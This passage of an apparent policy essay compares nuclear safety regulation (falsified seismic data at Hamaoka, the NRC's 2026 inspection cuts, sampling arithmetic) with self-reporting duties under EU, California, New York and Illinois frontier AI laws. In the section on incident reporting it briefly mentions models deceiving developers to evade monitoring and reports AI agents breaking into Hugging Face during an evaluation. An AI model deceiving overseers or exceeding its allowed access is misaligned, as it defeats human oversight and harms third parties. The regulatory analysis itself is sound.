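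A simplified example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose a single number described each wave's strength, and simulations produced values spread evenly between 800 and 1,200. The average of 20 randomly chosen waves would be close to 1,000. An employee who wanted a lower figure could pick a wave of 850 and add 19 others between 800 and 900 that also averaged about 850. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find no error. But if she ran the simulation herself with 20 random waves, she would get an average below 900 less than once in 10,000 attempts, so she would probably catch the fraud.

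The NRA broadly approved the ground motion in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). In February 2025, a whistleblower told the agency about the manipulation. The NRA began questioning Chubu in May, and the company admitted in December that its internal investigation had confirmed the misconduct. Chubu made the matter public on 5 January 2026. Two days later, the NRA's chairman said the review might have to start from scratch, including the parts already approved, according to Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026).

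A committee of outside lawyers confirmed the fraud in September 2026, finding improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect ground-motion assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported that the falsification had started by about 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. The committee also heard that departments felt under pressure over delays to the restart. A licensee that needs approval before it can earn money from a reactor has a strong incentive to conceal bad news, so reapproval can encourage false data as well as expose it.

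Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reports that Chubu also tried to hide the misconduct, for example by overwriting the selected data. Chubu withdrew both applications that September, the first time misconduct had led to such a withdrawal. In November, it announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company asked one former president to voluntarily return half of six months' pay.

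Hamaoka is strong evidence that a full review does not protect a regulator from false reports. The NRA examined the application for more than ten years and still approved false data on one of the most important questions. An update duty would have done no better, since Chubu would have written the updates. Reapproval's one important advantage was that the reactors, shut since 2011, could not restart until the review was complete, so nobody was running them on the basis of the false figures. Under an open-ended licence, they could have been operating throughout.

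A full review can expose altered data. In February 2020, the NRA said Japan Atomic Power had rewritten drilling data from its Tsuruga plant, mostly at points crucial to deciding whether a fault beneath the reactor was active. The company said the changes were unintentional and reflected a change in its method of observation. The NRA later halted its assessment, according to Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021).

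CNIC wants the NRA to require companies to submit their original data, publish them, and make each calculation traceable to the people who did it. These rules would make drilling results and simulated waves easier to check. They would also help in a regime based on updates, though the regulator would still need staff who could repeat the most important calculations.

### Choosing a check for each failure

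Tips from whistleblowers led to the successful investigations at both TEPCO and Hamaoka. Regulators can't schedule tips as they do inspections, but they can decide how to treat informants. In the TEPCO case, NISA disclosed its informant's name and took two years to publish the case. The NRA opened its inquiry within three months of the tip about Hamaoka but didn't get an admission until December.

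These cases can't show how often each instrument works. If an inspector notices an outdated drawing and the licensee corrects it the same week, nobody holds an inquiry, so the well-known cases are mostly ones in which the ordinary checks failed. They still show what information a check would have needed to succeed. The table assumes competent regulators with enough time, which several of these agencies lacked.

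| Failure | Update duty | Inspection | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record (TEPCO, Creusot Forge, Hamaoka) | Unlikely, because the licensee can falsify the update or repeat a supplier's false data | Yes, if inspectors take measurements or obtain records from someone else | Only if reviewers test the original data or repeat calculations |
| Incomplete answer (Davis-Besse) | Unlikely, unless the duty covers the missing fact | Yes, if inspectors examine the equipment in question | Possibly, but damage may develop between reviews |
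| Record that no longer matches the plant (Millstone) | Yes, if the licensee tracks changes properly and somebody checks the update | Yes, if inspectors compare the plant with its safety report | Yes, though perhaps years late |
| Record that matches the plant but not current knowledge (Fukushima Daiichi) | Only if the duty covers new studies of hazards | Unlikely, because the plant matches its documents | Yes, if the review covers the hazard and has a firm deadline |

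## What inspectors can and cannot confirm

Inspectors can catch many false and outdated records by measuring the equipment or comparing it with the file. But a nuclear plant has thousands of components, and its licensee writes far more records than outsiders could read, so NRC inspectors check samples. In early 2026, the NRC's commissioners cut the hours inspectors are due to spend at each site by about two-fifths. The American argument against reviews every ten years relies on inspection, so the cut weakens it unless fewer hours are enough.

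### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The NRC has overseen reactors through the Reactor Oversight Process since 2000, when it replaced a system that critics considered subjective and inconsistent. It gets its information from licensees, which regularly report performance indicators such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, and from inspections. These include a baseline programme at every site, however well the site performs. The programme covers seven subjects: events that could start an accident, the systems that respond to one, the barriers that contain radioactive material, emergency planning, radiation doses to workers, radiation doses to the public, and protection against sabotage.

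The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each site. They walk round the plant, watch tests and read the licensee's records. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and security.

Suppose a resident inspector at the invented plant watches a test in which the emergency generator reaches only 900 of its 1,000 kilowatts because a technician fitted the wrong fuel filter. She decides whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, NRC staff estimate how much it raised the risk of an accident, which depends partly on how long the filter was in place. They then give the finding a colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red for the most serious. The performance indicators use the same colours.

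The NRC uses any result worse than green to place the plant in one of the five columns of its Action Matrix. A plant in column 1 gets only the baseline inspections. One white finding moves it to column 2 and brings an extra inspection. Scrutiny increases with each column, and the NRC does not allow a plant in column 5 to operate.

The licensee must also record the wrong filter in its corrective action programme, where its staff log faults, rank them, look for causes and track repairs. Inspectors examine only some of these entries closely, so the NRC also checks whether the programme as a whole works.

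The inspector can confirm the generator's output and the new filter, but none of these steps compares the generator with the standard for new plants.

### What a sample can reveal

Suppose the invented plant closes 500 corrective action records in a year, and five of them wrongly describe a repair as finished. An inspector picks 30 records at random and compares each with the equipment. The chance that the first wrong record is outside her sample is 470 in 500, the chance for the second is then 469 in 499, and so on. Multiplying the five chances gives a 73 per cent chance that she misses all five, so she has about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she checks only 19 records, her chance falls to about 18 per cent. She would have to check 225 for a 95 per cent chance.

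An agency can reduce inspection hours and still check as many items as before, by sending fewer people or ending duplicate visits. NRC inspectors also concentrate on the equipment that matters most in an accident instead of choosing at random, which can make a small sample more useful than a large one.

If the inspector knows which 100 records concern the most important equipment, and four of the five wrong ones are among them, checking 19 of those 100 gives her a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is twice the chance she would have if she checked 30 of all 500 at random. But if all five wrong records are among the other 400, she will find none of them. The licensee may also know which records she is likely to choose.

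More frequent inspections also make detection more likely. If nobody corrects the five records, an inspector who draws a fresh random sample of 30 every year has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one of them within three years, compared with 27 per cent for an inspector who comes only once in that time.

These figures also apply only if the fault appears in a record. If the technician never reported the wrong filter, no sample of the licensee's records will reveal it. The inspector has to start with the generator, notice the filter, and then look for the record that should exist. This tests whether the records are complete, whereas starting from the records tests whether they are true. Resident inspectors can do both tests, but a specialist who reads files in a regional office needs someone at the plant for either.

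### Faults that inspectors overlook

An inspector can also check a wrong record without noticing the error. If she recognises only 60 per cent of the wrong records she checks, her chance of finding one in a random sample of 30 drops from 27 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Violations that nobody notices don't appear in the NRC's data, so researchers have to infer them. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, did this with data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. He built a statistical model of how often violations occurred in the period covered by each inspection, then extended it to allow for violations that inspectors missed and violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. With this model he could examine how detection rates varied among inspectors, rank plants by their tendency to break the rules, and study whether undetected violations were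 related to abnormal occurrences.

Suppose two inspectors visit the same plants under similar conditions, and one finds an average of six violations per visit while the other finds three. The second inspector is probably missing at least half of the violations. If there are on average three more that both inspectors miss, the true average is nine, but comparing their results can't reveal that. Estimating how many violations every inspector misses requires further assumptions about how violations arise.

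The inspections Feinstein studied long predate the present system, so his results don't give a detection rate for today's inspectors, but some of the variation seems to have persisted. In 2013 GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the NRC analyse why its regional offices differed in identifying and resolving findings. The NRC gave its inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, and the regions' results became more alike. A plant's record can therefore depend partly on who inspects it, which matters when the agency inspects plants less because they have few findings.

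### What the NRC decided in 2026

A 2024 law and a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome. In February 2026, the agency's executive director for operations sent the commissioners the staff's main proposals in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The staff proposed cutting baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site from an estimated 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, a 38 per cent reduction that included the savings on security.

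According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners approved most of this on 25 March but made two important changes. The staff had wanted to end the routine team inspection of corrective action programmes, but the commissioners kept a smaller version. They also reduced the staff's proposed annual team inspection of engineering to once every three years. They decided on security a week later.

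| Subject | Before the decisions | Staff proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | About 280 hours a year | 175 hours every year | 175 hours every three years |
| Corrective action programme | Team of four every two years | No routine team | Team of two every three years, with a narrower scope |
| Licensees' performance indicators | Separate inspection procedure | Checks within other inspections | As proposed |
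| Attack drills in each three-year cycle | One run by the NRC and one run by the licensee, with NRC inspectors watching | Two run by the NRC | One of each for now, then one run by the licensee, with the NRC watching |
| Defenders fail in an NRC-run drill | Green finding | No finding for the failure itself | As proposed |

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a public summary from March, still gives the reduction as 38 per cent, but the two changes make it larger. In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy calculate for the NRC that the corrective action team adds back 35 hours a year, while less frequent engineering inspections save another 117. That would leave about 1,163 hours a year, 42 per cent fewer than before, although the commissioners' changes to the attack drills could alter the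 total slightly.

All of these figures are planning estimates of direct inspection time. Accounts from 2010 give about 6,000 hours per plant, but an NRC spokesman said in 2026 that annual inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours since 2018. The older total may include work such as preparation and report writing, so the difference is not evidence of a cut.

Some of the savings look sensible. Flood protection inspectors, for example, were walking through areas that colleagues already visited under two other procedures, and the NRC merged the work. Other changes reduce the number of things inspectors look at. The usual range for fire inspections falls to 12–20 areas of the plant, from 16–24. The NRC also designed one of its new radiation inspections so that inspectors can do all of it remotely, because it consists almost entirely of reading documents and checking data. That saves travel,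 but inspectors who work remotely will see only the licensee's documents.

The NRC is also dropping its separate inspection of performance indicators, and inspectors will check them during other work instead. King justifies the change by saying that inspectors had found very few violations in the licensees' data, and that few of those changed how the NRC rated a plant.

The NRC staff originally planned to create better indicators first and then cut the inspections that these made unnecessary. They dropped the new indicators after industry representatives argued that the NRC already had access to enough plant data, but they went ahead with the cuts. So the NRC is not replacing the lost inspection hours with fuller reports from licensees.

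### Faults that licensees find themselves

In an earlier decision, on 26 January, the commissioners said a white finding would no longer count toward a plant's rating in the Action Matrix if the licensee had identified the problem itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors will still follow up the finding before the NRC closes it.

This should encourage licensees to look for faults. It lowers the penalty for reporting a fault, but not the cost of repairing it. It also gives licensees a reason to claim that they found a fault first, and the commissioners told the staff to define clearly what counts as finding it first.

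The commissioners also decided that several white results together would no longer move a plant from column 2 to column 3. Suppose the licensee of the invented plant finds three white faults in its emergency power system within a year. Each gets a follow-up inspection, but the plant can stay in column 1 with plants that have had no such faults. The NRC will know about all three, but its main table will no longer show that they occurred at one plant. A review every ten years would cover them together.

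### Attack drills

Nuclear plants must defend against armed attackers, and the NRC tests their guards in drills with mock attackers and laser equipment. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, which King (2026) sent to the commissioners in February, would cut direct security inspection by about half. The commissioners approved most of it in April, replacing eight of the eleven security procedures with two new ones. Cybersecurity inspections will occur every three years instead of every two.

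Licensees can now help design the drills that the NRC runs. The agency chooses the targets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, the licensee writes the detailed scenario, and NRC staff approve it. The current three-year cycle began in January 2026. When it ends, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* memo of April 2026, the NRC will watch a single drill conducted by the licensee and move away from providing the mock attackers and laser equipment. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how this will work. They had argued instead for two NRC-run drills, because a single drill can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack.

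In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) strongly opposes the change. He directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned for stricter security for more than twenty years. He writes that by 1998 mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested, even though the owners had improved their defences beforehand. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC raised its security standards, and Congress later required it to run mock attacks at least every three years. Lyman says about 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year.

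The fall in failures suggests that the system of standards and tests worked, though it doesn't show how much the NRC's control of the drills contributed. If licensees supply both the attackers and the defenders, they will resemble the factories in Gujarat that chose and paid their own auditors. NRC inspectors will still see how the guards respond to the staged attack, but they can't tell how the guards would have handled a harder one that the licensee chose not to stage.

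Lyman also calls the plan "legally dubious". The law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include attack drills, and to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. The NRC could argue that it is still conducting the evaluation when it watches a licensee's drill, but it would have a harder time showing that it had reduced the conflict of interest.

### Few findings and the need for inspection

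The NRC's first reason for inspecting less is that plants perform better than they did in 2000. King reports that the yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that significantly raise the risk of damage to the reactor core) has fallen by about 60 per cent. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than green was about 70 per cent lower after 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds.

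The shutdown figures are good evidence, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is present. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that emergency equipment installed after Fukushima has lowered the risk at American plants. But planned inspection hours fell only from 2,165 to about 2,000 a year over these 25 years. The trend therefore shows that plants can improve while the NRC inspects them at that level, but not that they would have improved as much with 1,200 hours. King acknowledges that the staff could not calculate exactly how many hours the NRC needs.

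The second reason is that inspectors find little in well-established programmes. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, a CNN article by Nilsen (2026), describes an internal video in which Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that security, radiation protection and emergency planning take a lot of time and "don't yield a lot of findings". He attributed this to the licensees' good practices.

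Inspection findings may fall because the licensee has corrected faults, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose a plant has 100 faults and inspectors notice 20 per cent of them, producing 20 findings. The number of findings falls to ten if the licensee corrects half the faults, but also if all the faults remain and inspectors notice only 10 per cent of them. Findings can also be rare because licensees prepare for inspections, in which case faults may become more common once the inspections stop. In the Norwegian experiment, companies behaved better in the year after a visit.

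King's data show that the number of findings depends on inspection as well as on the plants. Green findings fell to their lowest number in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. King therefore gave green findings less weight than precursors and shutdowns in judging whether plants had improved. But the staff still used findings per inspection hour to help decide which procedures to cut, and the missing findings matter most in that decision.

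The staff also cut inspections that had produced many findings, including those of cybersecurity, where the staff attributed the findings to the requirements being new. Inspections of corrective action programmes produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other procedure. Only 12 of these were white, and the team that visited every two years discovered none of the 12, so the staff proposed ending its routine visits. Each explanation is reasonable by itself. But if few findings justify a cut in one area and many findings don't prevent one in another, the number of findings plays little part in deciding how often the NRC should inspect.

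Commissioner Marzano (2026) approved most of the package in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* and explained why minor findings can be valuable. Engineering inspectors mostly look for equipment that is close to failing, so their findings are usually green. A poorly maintained generator causes no trouble until the grid fails, when it is too late for an inspection to help. Marzano wanted to keep the engineering inspection annual and warned that the changes together meant relying more on licensees to find their own faults. He and Weaver also argued for keeping the corrective action team. Commissioner Wright agreed in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, because a visiting team sees a licensee's programme with fresh eyes.

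Findings will become a weaker guide because the commissioners also raised the threshold for recording them. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment operable now counts as minor. Suppose an inspector discovers that the invented plant's licensee calculated the load on its generator as 850 kilowatts when it is really 950. The generator can still supply the load, so the error would probably be minor. The licensee would have to correct it, but the NRC would not record it as a green finding in its public report. King expects fewer green findings as a result, and lists lower public confidence among the drawbacks. One of the NRC's regional administrators formally declined to concur with the proposals over the new threshold, but the agency has not published the dissent.

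### What the critics want to know

The critics disagree about how dangerous the cuts are. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that licensees had missed. The employee didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but thought inspectors would overlook more. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to cuts in themselves, provided the agency carefully evaluated the results. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the Commission, was more worried about political influence. She compared the situation to Japan's before Fukushima, where regulators had in effect let the operator police itself.

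Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman on 18 September. They questioned whether the agency had studied the combined effect of all its recent changes. They also asked for the internal dissents, a list of inspections that the NRC had narrowed or postponed, and the results that would make it restore a requirement (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Other members of Congress support the new inspection programme. In May, Shelley Moore Capito, chair of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, welcomed it and the savings it would bring (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026).

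The letter's most useful question is the one about restoring requirements. The commissioners say the NRC can increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly, but their decisions set no numerical threshold. Some signs of decline, such as more shutdowns, would be obvious. Others would normally appear first as minor inspection findings, and the NRC will now make fewer inspections and record fewer minor problems. One drawback King lists is that the agency may recognise the early signs of decline later.

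Rebuilding the inspection programme could also take time. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. The agency also missed its 2025 target for completing baseline inspections, which Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, attributes to the government shutdown. The new programme gives resident inspectors some work that regional specialists used to do, and the commissioners have asked for the residents to get extra training.

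### Is enough of the plant inspected?

When the NRC compared its system with ten-yearly reviews in 2010, it based its case partly on how much inspecting it did. The 2026 decisions cut total inspection by about two-fifths and engineering inspection by nearly 80 per cent, from about 280 hours a year to about 58. Engineering inspection is the part of the programme most like the design section of a ten-yearly review, because its inspectors look for hidden flaws in calculations and modifications. King acknowledges, in a list of drawbacks, that inspectors may miss some of these flaws without large teams and detailed study of a plant's design.

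The new engineering inspection will focus on recent work. At the invented plant, that should help inspectors notice the cooling circuit added in year 12, which overloads the generator. But if the last inspection was in year 11, the next one isn't due until year 14. Until then, the plant depends on its own engineers to notice the overload, or on a resident inspector who happens to choose that modification for review.

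Self-reporting relies on somebody checking enough of the licensee's reports against the installation. This still works fairly well for equipment that resident inspectors can see and test, but it was always weaker for design calculations and for faults that nobody had recorded. In 2026 the NRC reduced the inspections best suited to finding design errors, along with the corrective action visits that can help find unrecorded faults. Better performance may mean that the remaining checks are enough, but the agency has not yet shown this, and its assessment of the changes isn't due until December 2028. For now, the NRC has a weaker case for doing without ten-yearly reviews than it had in 2010.

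## What AI laws ask developers to report, and who checks it

American nuclear reactors can run for decades without a full reassessment, but each one needed a federal regulator's approval before it started up. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois do not require such approval for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They regulate these models mainly by requiring developers to report on themselves, so the reports have to replace both initial approval and periodic reapproval.

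### Registration without approval

Two of the state laws include a requirement that resembles a licence. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text of the state's RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require a similar statement from January 2027, renewed every year.

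A developer that does not file a statement loses its right to operate, as it would if a licence expired. But filing amounts to registration rather than approval, because the statement has to identify only the developer, its offices, its main owners and some contact people. An official can accept it without knowing anything about the model. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is also small, at $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Over a year, the daily penalty adds up to $365,000 for a company whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

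The European Union's AI Act doesn't require approval of these models either. Developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Like HSE's power to suspend an offshore safety case, the power to recall a model depends on the regulator finding a reason to use it.

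### The laws side by side

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first of the state laws. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and place most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic risk", defined as a material risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the California and New York laws as the beginning of a national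 standard in practice.

In September 2026 California added two laws about outside checkers, SB 813 and AB 1405, and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

| Instrument | Who writes the report? | Regular update | Early update | Who can inspect or audit? | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developer | Every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | Material change to the model or its use, serious incident, new evidence of risk | The Commission; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
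| California SB 53 | Developer | Framework yearly; summary of internal-use risks every three months | New or substantially modified model; changed framework within 30 days; incident within 15 days | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | As in California, plus disclosure statement every two years | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Nobody routinely | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
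| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, plus an auditor | As in California, plus disclosure statement and audit every year | As in New York | Third-party auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Disclosure statement January 2027, framework and audit January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside organisations that assess AI systems | None under SB 813, which is voluntary | None under SB 813 | Certified verification organisations and registered auditors | None for staying out of SB 813 | SB 813 January 2027 |
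| White House accord | Company | None in law | None in law | External auditor | None | September 2026 |

### How a model report changes under the EU Code

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the Code voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Act by other means. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025.

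The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers to using at least the state of the art where necessary, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, like the standard used in ten-yearly nuclear reviews.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, so it closely resembles a safety case. The developer redacts only what national security laws require and gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report.

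Suppose a developer releases a model in January and in March wants to let it operate a user's computer. This deliberate change could undermine the original argument for safety, so the developer must redo the risk assessment and update the report before offering the feature. In May, outside researchers show that the developer's tests missed a dangerous capability. The developer must update the report again within a reasonable time, even though the model hasn't changed. It sends each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why.

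The developer should also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is still among its most capable. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. It also goes beyond the American nuclear rules in one respect, because a developer that follows the Code has to reconsider its conclusion when new evidence seriously weakens it. But the developer decides whether the evidence is good enough, and people who don't want to delay a product may find reasons to doubt it, as TEPCO's managers doubted their engineers' tsunami estimate.

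### How a published framework becomes enforceable in California

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). The developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards, but the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't follow them.

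For example, a developer's framework might promise two weeks of testing before every release to check whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the developer releases a model after one week of testing, it has broken SB 53. But it could instead change the framework to require only one week, as long as it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. The justification can't be materially false or misleading, but the law gives nobody the power to reject it.

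American nuclear licensees judge some of their own changes by the NRC's tests, but a developer under SB 53 writes its own tests, so the law is self-regulation with a legal penalty for breaking the rules. It still has some value, because before 2026 a developer could quietly ignore its published safety policy, and now it has to change the policy in public, where employees, customers and rivals can see what it has given up.

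The arrangement also gives developers a reason to be vague. The Attorney General could easily prove that a company skipped a promised two-week test, but would struggle to prove that it failed to carry out "appropriate testing". New York's wording may help a little, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

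### What the regulator sees

The AI Office gets much more information than the American states do.

| Document | EU AI Office, under the Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | In full | Published version, which the developer may redact |
| Assessment of a new model | In full, in the model report | Published summary |
| Assessment of risks from internal use | No separate report | Confidential summary |
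| Serious incident | Report with details and follow-up | Date, reasons it qualifies, and a short description |
| Third-party compliance audit | None required | Redacted report, in Illinois only |
| Detailed test results | On request | Not routinely |

Before publishing documents, developers in the three states may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the laws gives a state agency a routine right to read that text. An official who suspects a problem therefore starts with roughly the same documents as the public, plus the confidential summaries and incident reports.

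The summaries on internal use matter because a developer may use its most capable model internally before selling it, and the state laws require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. According to the California Legislature's analysis of late changes to SB 53, lawmakers removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and had developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. The summaries are due every three months, but a California developer can specify another "reasonable schedule". Developers in New York and Illinois need the agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

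Developers also don't have to report many events that a safety engineer would want to know about. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably argue that a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 didn't qualify. The EU Code, by contrast, requires an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

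Nuclear regulators learn a great deal from minor events that injure nobody, but the state AI laws mostly don't require developers to report such events. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days, though the shorter deadline makes little difference if the developer doesn't have to report the event.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none. California lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections late in the process, which was unfortunate given that TEPCO's informant had worked for a contractor.

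### Small penalties and expensive safeguards

The condition for truthful reporting also applies to developers. A developer that cares only about money will report a fault if reporting it costs no more, on average, than concealing it.

Suppose a developer realises after a release that it left out a safeguard its framework promised. Withdrawing the model for a few days to add the safeguard would cost $20 million, and the state doesn't penalise companies that report their own faults. Under SB 53, a fault that the developer conceals and the state discovers would cost $21 million, made up of the same $20 million and a $1 million fine. Reporting the fault therefore has the lower expected cost only if the chance of discovery is above 95 per cent. With the $3 million fine for a later violation in New York and Illinois, the chance has to be above 87 per cent. If the developer has $20 billion in worldwide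 revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, and the chance has to be above only about 3 per cent.

The American penalties are not as weak as they look. A developer that conceals a fault may commit more than one violation, because it also makes false statements, and a scandal could cost it far more than the fine. The EU figure is also a maximum, and the Commission may never impose it. Even so, the state penalties are so small that whether a developer pays for an expensive safeguard depends mostly on its conscience and concern for its reputation.

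Earlier versions of both laws had heavier penalties. The maximum in SB 53 was $10 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and required annual safety reviews. A $10 million penalty would lower the chance of discovery needed in the example to 67 per cent, which is still more than a state with no inspectors is likely to achieve.

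### Audits in Illinois and optional checks in California

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws also required audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted annual third-party audits to start in 2030, so that a "nascent industry" of AI auditors would have time to grow. New York's bill required large developers to hire outside auditors until legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois is therefore the first state to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

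From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosures, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

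Cooley (2026), another law firm, calls this a significant change from self-reported compliance, because developers will have to show that their processes work as intended. But developers choose those processes themselves. If a developer's framework requires one week of tests, the auditor can confirm that the tests ran for a week, but needn't judge whether a week was enough. The audit doesn't cover incident reports, because they come under a separate section of the law.

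The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits financial interests between the two companies and payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois requires none of the measures that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment, such as random assignment and payment from a central fund.

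With its new laws, California is trying to improve the supply of AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. These organisations will have to show that they have suitable expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. The state must certify such organisations by January 2028, according to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets its own standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

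The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding than Illinois law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would break no law, though the accord could still encourage good habits. The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, under an executive order that IAPP describes. The accord could matter more if those laws don't survive.

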